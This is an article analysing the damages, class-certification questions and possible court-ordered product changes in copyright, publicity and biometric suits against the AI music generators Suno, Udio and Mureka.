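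California also has a statute that protects a person's identity for 70 years after death, but the Isbell plaintiffs rely on the state's common law, which does not help heirs. Tennessee's rule is the most favorable to famous people. It allows Presley's estate to sue 49 years after his death because the estate has never stopped using his identity commercially.

Heirs cannot simply choose the best of these laws. Marilyn Monroe died in California in 1962, but her estate maintained that she had been a New York resident, partly to avoid California taxes. When companies that held her rights later tried to rely on California's publicity statute, the Ninth Circuit held them to the estate's claim that she had lived in New York. New York law at the time did not provide a right of publicity after death.

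If Colón was a New York resident when he died, his widow can sue under the state's newer law until 2066. The plaintiffs also typed in the name of Héctor Lavoe, the singer in Colón's band who made Colón's early records famous, when they used Suno. Lavoe's heirs can't sue under the same law because he died in New York in 1993, 28 years too early to be covered.

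## What a loss would cost Suno and other AI music companies

Willie Colón's widow can collect $2,000 without proving any loss if she wins under the New York law that protects dead performers. Eminem's publisher can ask for $150,000 if it proves that Suno wilfully infringed a single song. Copyright damages are calculated for each work, while most identity laws calculate them for each person, who may have made hundreds of works.

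### What each law awards

A copyright owner can claim its losses and the infringer's profits, or it can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and which a jury sets within a range fixed by Congress. Identity laws require no registration, but a copyright owner can choose statutory damages only if it registered the work early enough, usually before the infringement began. This requirement may be why the class proposed in *Justice v. Suno* (2025) contains only artists with US registrations, which excludes the many independent musicians who never register.

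The table lists the sums available under federal copyright law and under those laws in Isbell's case that set a minimum.

| Claim | Counted by | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Work | $750 | $30,000, or $150,000 if wilful |
| Circumvention | Act | $200 | $2,500 |
| Removing information that identifies the owner | Violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Illinois biometric law | Violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional | Actual loss, if greater |
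| Illinois publicity law | Usually the person | $1,000 | Actual loss and profits |
| Washington publicity law | Usually the person | $1,500 | Actual loss and profits |
| Hawaii publicity law | Usually the person | $10,000 | Actual loss and profits |
| Ohio publicity law | Usually the person | $2,500 | $10,000, or actual loss instead |
| Puerto Rico publicity law | Violation | $750 | $20,000, or $100,000 if intentional or grossly negligent |
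| New York, for the dead | Usually the person | $2,000 | Actual loss and profits |
| Texas, for the dead | Usually the person | $2,500 | Actual loss and profits |

The other laws in the case, including Tennessee's statute and California's common law, set no general minimum for damages, so a musician has to prove a loss or show that some of Suno's profits came from using the musician's identity. A star may be able to prove a large loss. In 2015 a Chicago jury awarded Michael Jordan $8.9 million under the Illinois statute for one supermarket advertisement. A session player who has never endorsed anything might struggle to prove any loss.

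Illinois's biometric law used to be far more expensive for defendants. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a case about restaurant workers who scanned their fingerprints to use company computers, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a new violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The legislature amended the law in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now owes that person at most one recovery. If Suno took voiceprints from 100 recordings by each of 1,000 singers, at the higher rate it would owe $500 million under the old rule and $5 million under the new one.

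Judges have disagreed about whether the amendment covers cases already pending. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit* reports that a Chicago judge allowed the railway company Union Pacific to take the question to the appeals court. The dispute matters less to Suno, because musicians first sued it over voiceprints in October 2025 and it released v4.5, v5 and v5.5 after the amendment. It could still matter for models that Suno trained earlier.

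The amendment limits repeated awards for collecting and disclosing data, but it doesn't mention profiting from data or failing to publish a retention policy, so the plaintiffs could still seek repeated awards for those violations. They could also argue that a new codec is a new method of collection.

### A thousand recordings and a thousand singers

Suppose a court finds that Suno wilfully infringed 1,000 recordings and recklessly took the voiceprints of 1,000 Illinois singers. At the highest copyright rate, the recordings would cost it $150 million. The singers would cost it $5 million at $5,000 each. In general, if a court awards $d_w$ for each of $W$ works and $d_p$ for each person, the two bills are equal when the number of people is

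$$N = \frac{W d_w}{d_p}.$$

For 1,000 recordings, that means 30,000 singers, or 150,000 if Suno was only negligent. Both numbers depend heavily on the award per recording.

| Recordings | Award for each | Singers needed at $5,000 | Singers needed at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $150,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | $22,500 | 4,500 | 22,500 |
| 1,000 | $3,100 | 620 | 3,100 |
| 60,202 | $150,000 | 1.8 million | 9 million |
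| 60,202 | $3,100 | 37,000 | 187,000 |

The $22,500 figure is the damages a Boston jury awarded for each of 30 songs that Joel Tenenbaum, a student, had shared online. The First Circuit upheld the $675,000 total in 2013. The $3,100 figure is roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay per book in a 2025 settlement. The last two rows use the number of recordings in the labels' second suit against Suno.

Illinois has fewer than 13 million residents, so it can't have 1.8 million singers with recordings. But 37,000 is conceivable. If Suno trained on recordings by a million American singers, and Illinois had its share by population, about that many of them would be from Illinois.

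Settlements narrow the gap further. In 2022 a jury found that the railway BNSF had violated the biometric law 45,600 times, once for each truck driver in the class, and the judge entered judgment for $228 million. He later ordered a new trial on damages, concluding that the law allows the full amount but does not require it. BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 a driver. At that rate 1,000 singers would receive $1.6 million, compared with $3.1 million for 1,000 recordings at the rate in Anthropic's settlement, which reduces the ratio from thirty to about two.

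The biometric law is most dangerous to companies that collect biometric data from their own customers. The certified class in the Amazon Alexa case has about 1.2 million members, who together could claim $6 billion at the higher rate. Suno's 12 million users might have a similar claim if Suno handled their voices improperly, but Isbell's class is limited to Illinois musicians.

### The sums in the pending copyright suits

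Complete Music Update (2026) calculated that the labels' first suit, over 560 recordings, could cost Suno up to $84 million. The second suit, over 60,202 recordings, raises the combined maximum to about $9.1 billion, well above Suno's $5.4 billion valuation. A much smaller judgment could still be ruinous, because the valuation doesn't measure how much cash Suno could pay. Damages at the per-recording rate awarded in Tenenbaum would total about $1.4 billion, more than three times what Suno raised in June.

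| Suit | Works | At $750 | At $3,100 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, first suit | 560 | $420,000 | $1.7 million | $84 million |
| Universal and Sony, second suit | 60,202 | $45 million | $187 million | $9 billion |
| Presley rights holders | 859 | $644,000 | $2.7 million | $129 million |
| Eight Mile Style | 269 | $202,000 | $834,000 | $40 million |

To get more than $30,000 a work, a plaintiff has to show that the infringement was wilful, meaning that Suno knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk. In *UMG Recordings v. Suno* (2026), the labels quote an early investor who said he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had had licences from the start. Justice's complaint quotes an investor who described lawsuits from labels as "the risk we had to underwrite". The remarks show that investors in Suno expected legal trouble, but someone can expect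 a lawsuit and still believe the conduct is legal. Suno can point to the judges who have accepted fair use for AI training. If the labels can't prove wilfulness, the maximum damages in their two suits fall to $1.8 billion.

Suno might also try to reduce the number of works counted for damages, since the Copyright Act treats a compilation as one work and labels release songs on albums. That argument looks weak in Massachusetts because the First Circuit ruled in 1993 that each episode of a television series counted separately if it had economic value by itself. Songs seem similar, as listeners can stream one without the rest of its album.

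If Suno wins on fair use and loses on circumvention, the maximum drops much further. One act of circumvention for each of the labels' 60,762 recordings would cost Suno $152 million at the maximum of $2,500 per act, or $12 million at the minimum of $200. The law has no rule for counting acts. If each download counts as an act, a song that Suno downloaded three times would lead to three awards.

The owners of Presley's and Eminem's music are demanding "hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages", according to Law360. Their two lists contain 1,128 compositions. At $150,000 each, infringement damages would be $169 million. Adding the highest awards for circumvention and for removing ownership information, once for each composition, brings the total to about $200 million. The Presley rights holders seem to have used a simpler version of this calculation against Anthropic. *Elvis Presley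 Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission* (Kreps, 2026) reports a demand of $41 million, which is $150,000 a song.

These are all maximums, and a case can settle for far less. Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The maximum, at $150,000 per book, was $72 billion. Anthropic settled after a judge had ruled that its training was fair use, so Suno might win a similar ruling and still have to pay a large sum for its YouTube downloads.

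### Why certification decides the value of Isbell's case

Anthropic settled within six weeks of Alsup's decision to certify the authors' class, which meant it faced the owners of hundreds of thousands of books instead of three authors.

Isbell's case depends even more on class certification, because the minimum awards for only 20 plaintiffs would be trivial for a company of Suno's size. Ike Reilly, a singer from Illinois, could collect $5,000 under the state's biometric law. The Chicks might prove substantial losses, but they would have to show how much Suno's use of their identity cost them.

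Class actions over intellectual property used to be rare because questions such as similarity and damages usually differ from one owner to the next, as White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025) explains. To certify a class for damages, a judge has to find that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ. AI companies make this easier in one respect, because they treat millions of works the same way.

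#### Registered books and accepted names

The book class was clearly defined. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but a book qualified only if it had a standard identifying number and its owner had registered the copyright in time. The lawyers could list the qualifying books by checking the pirate libraries' catalogues against the Copyright Office's records.

Nobody keeps an equivalent register of musicians. For most classes, the August complaint in *Isbell v. Suno* (2026) instead tests whether Suno accepts a musician's name as a prompt, which can't distinguish between two musicians who share a name. For example, an American film composer and an Australian classical guitarist are both named John Williams. If Suno responds to "John Williams" with an orchestral march, the result is evidence only about the composer.

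The Supreme Court created a further difficulty for plaintiffs in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could recover damages for the false label. The others had suffered no concrete harm because the label had stayed in TransUnion's files. Suno could likewise argue that a musician suffered no concrete harm if its system would accept the musician's name but no customer has ever typed it. The plaintiffs' own lawyers may have been the first to try some of the names.

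Visual artists suing the image generator Midjourney have proposed a narrower class. The court in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* describes it as limited to artists who appear on a particular list of names and whose names were "invoked within prompts" during the period of the lawsuit. Isbell's lawyers could propose a similar class using Suno's prompt records. They could also ask for any list of artists that Suno's filter uses to block musicians' names. If Suno keeps one, it would be the best available register of the class.

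#### Eighteen subclasses

The August complaint divides the musicians into eighteen subclasses, mostly by state. The plaintiffs want nine of them, including Illinois and California, certified for damages even if the judge rejects the rest.

The plaintiffs say the nine laws have similar requirements, but the laws differ in the damages they allow. Illinois, Washington, Hawaii and Puerto Rico have minimum awards, so a court could multiply a fixed sum by the number of class members. California, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Michigan have no minimum. A judge who certified a California class would need a way to calculate the losses of a stadium act and a wedding singer from the same evidence. One possible measure is a standard licence fee for the use of a name, if the market for such licences develops enough to set one.

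Another clause bars musicians from collecting twice for the same use and gives them the largest award available under any subclass. Puerto Rico's subclass, unlike most, isn't limited to residents, and Puerto Rican law allows up to $100,000 for an intentional violation. In theory, 100,000 musicians from anywhere could claim $10 billion under that law, more than the labels' maximum. A judge would have good reason to resist such a claim, because Puerto Rico is a small part of Suno's market and few of those musicians would live there.

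#### Certifying a single question

For the other nine subclasses, the plaintiffs would accept certification of the shared questions alone, including whether copyright law displaces their claims. Chang (2025) recommends this approach for copyright cases about AI, arguing that judges should isolate the basic liability questions at the outset even if nobody asks them to. She thinks most of the proposed classes will otherwise fail.

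A class limited to single questions would save thousands of musicians from having to prove how Suno's model works, which none of them could afford to do alone, but it would not pay them anything. A Tennessee guitarist would still have to bring a second proceeding to prove a loss, with no minimum award to attract a lawyer. Suno would therefore risk much less than it would from a class certified for damages, unless the answers led it to settle.

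The Illinois biometric class has the narrowest membership, but its potential damages are the simplest to calculate, because one decision about whether tokens are voiceprints would cover every singer in it.

### What a court could order Suno to change

An injunction could hurt Suno more than damages would. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno* reports that Isbell and his co-plaintiffs want an order against capturing, storing or exploiting musicians' "voices, names, and identifying attributes" without consent. The complaint also asks for the order to cover simulations. If the court granted the full order for a class of millions, it would be nearly impossible for Suno to train on recordings of any singer who had not consented.

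Without a certified class, an order would normally protect only the plaintiffs, and Suno could quickly block 20 names. Federal rules also allow a class that seeks only an injunction, which doesn't have to show that common questions outweigh individual ones. The August complaint doesn't request this kind of class, which is surprising given how much the plaintiffs want Suno to change.

No single change to the product would answer every claim.

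| Change | Claims it would answer | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the training copies | Continued storage of recordings | What the model has learned |
| Retrain on licensed music | Future copying without a licence | Names and imitated voices |
| Refuse musicians' names | Name prompts | Training, and imitation from a description |
| Check songs for copied words and tunes | Infringement of compositions | Imitated voices |
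| Check songs for recognisable voices | Vocal imitation | Training and names |
| Obtain written releases from singers | Voiceprints | Copyright in the recordings |

All of these concern the future, and Suno would still owe damages for what it had already done.

#### Deletion and retraining

Copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy its pirated files but not its models. Suno can't delete its own files now because they are evidence.

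Deleting files wouldn't remove anything from a trained model. *Justice v. Suno* alleges that songs become part of a neural network and are "not capable of deletion or retraction". That overstates what a model usually retains of any one song, but engineers have no reliable way to remove one from a large model. The dependable remedy is to train a new model without the song. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar remedy when it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

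Suno has in effect already carried out this remedy by retiring its older models and building v6. If Suno's account of v6 is accurate, an order to stop using the old models would change little. If Universal and Sony are right that v6 learned indirectly from unlicensed music, they could ask the court to extend the order to v6. If the court agreed, Suno would have no older product to offer instead.

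#### Blocking names

Refusing prompts that name artists is cheaper, and it would address the claim behind Isbell's classes. Suno would have to reject these prompts, including those with altered spellings of the names, instead of replacing the names with genre tags.

A strict filter would block innocent requests too. A filter that rejected the name of the rapper Common would also reject a request for a march in common time. The bands Boston, Kansas and Chicago share their names with places. Suno could have a language model judge what the user means, but it would wrongly block some requests and wrongly allow others.

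#### Screening for voices

To find imitated voices, Suno could compute a speaker embedding from each new song and compare it with embeddings of real singers. The software would need a very low rate of false matches. Suppose Suno compared each song with 10,000 singers, and the software wrongly matched one in every 1,000 pairs of voices. An ordinary song would then falsely match about ten singers. To wrongly flag only one song in 1,000, the software could make only one false match in ten million comparisons. A matching threshold that strict would miss many real imitations.

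The screening would create another legal problem, because a library of singers' embeddings is very close to what the Illinois Act means by a collection of voiceprints. Suno would need a written release from every Illinois singer in the library. A court that ordered Suno to stop imitating singers would therefore have to let those singers choose whether to be included, and any who refused would get less protection.

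### Udio and other generators

Sony is the only major label still suing Udio. On 29 June 2026 Judge Hellerstein refused to let it add 30,442 recordings to a case over 333, according to Music Business Worldwide. The original 333 could bring at most $50 million. In July Sony filed a second suit over the extra recordings. Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026) puts the potential damages in that suit at more than $4.5 billion. At the rate per work in Anthropic's settlement, it would be worth about $94 million.

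Udio's licences with Universal and Warner reduce its risk of claims over the largest catalogues, but they don't cover the independent artists who are suing both Udio and Suno. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno's latest legal opponent fought the tobacco industry* reports that Hagens Berman, which represented 13 states against the tobacco industry, joined the artists' cases in June. The firm is better funded than the artists' existing lawyers and large enough to pay for the years of work that class certification takes.

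Udio keeps songs on its own platform, which gives it a practical advantage if a court orders changes. It can remove an infringing song or an imitated voice after a complaint. Suno can delete a song from its own site, but can't recall a file that a subscriber has downloaded and released elsewhere.

Mureka, a music generator run by the Chinese company Kunlun Tech and Skywork AI of Singapore, also faces a proposed class action by independent musicians. Bloomberg Law's *Indie Artists File IP Lawsuit Over Another AI Music Platform* (2025) quotes Mureka's promise of "royalty-free substitutes for licensed music", which would help the plaintiffs argue that Mureka harms the market for their music. Even if the plaintiffs win, they could struggle to collect a judgment if the companies keep few assets in the United States.

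Google can pay almost any award, so lawyers have more reason to pursue a large class against it. A small company's inability to pay can shape a settlement. Clearview AI could not afford to compensate everyone in its biometric class, so in 2025 it settled by promising the class 23% of the company's value, a share then estimated at about $52 million. Suno's valuation would make a similar offer more attractive to musicians, though they would then profit from the company they had sued.

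An open model such as ACE-Step is the hardest to change by court order. Its developers could stop distributing it and train a replacement, but people who had already downloaded the original could keep running it on their own computers without any filter for names or voices.
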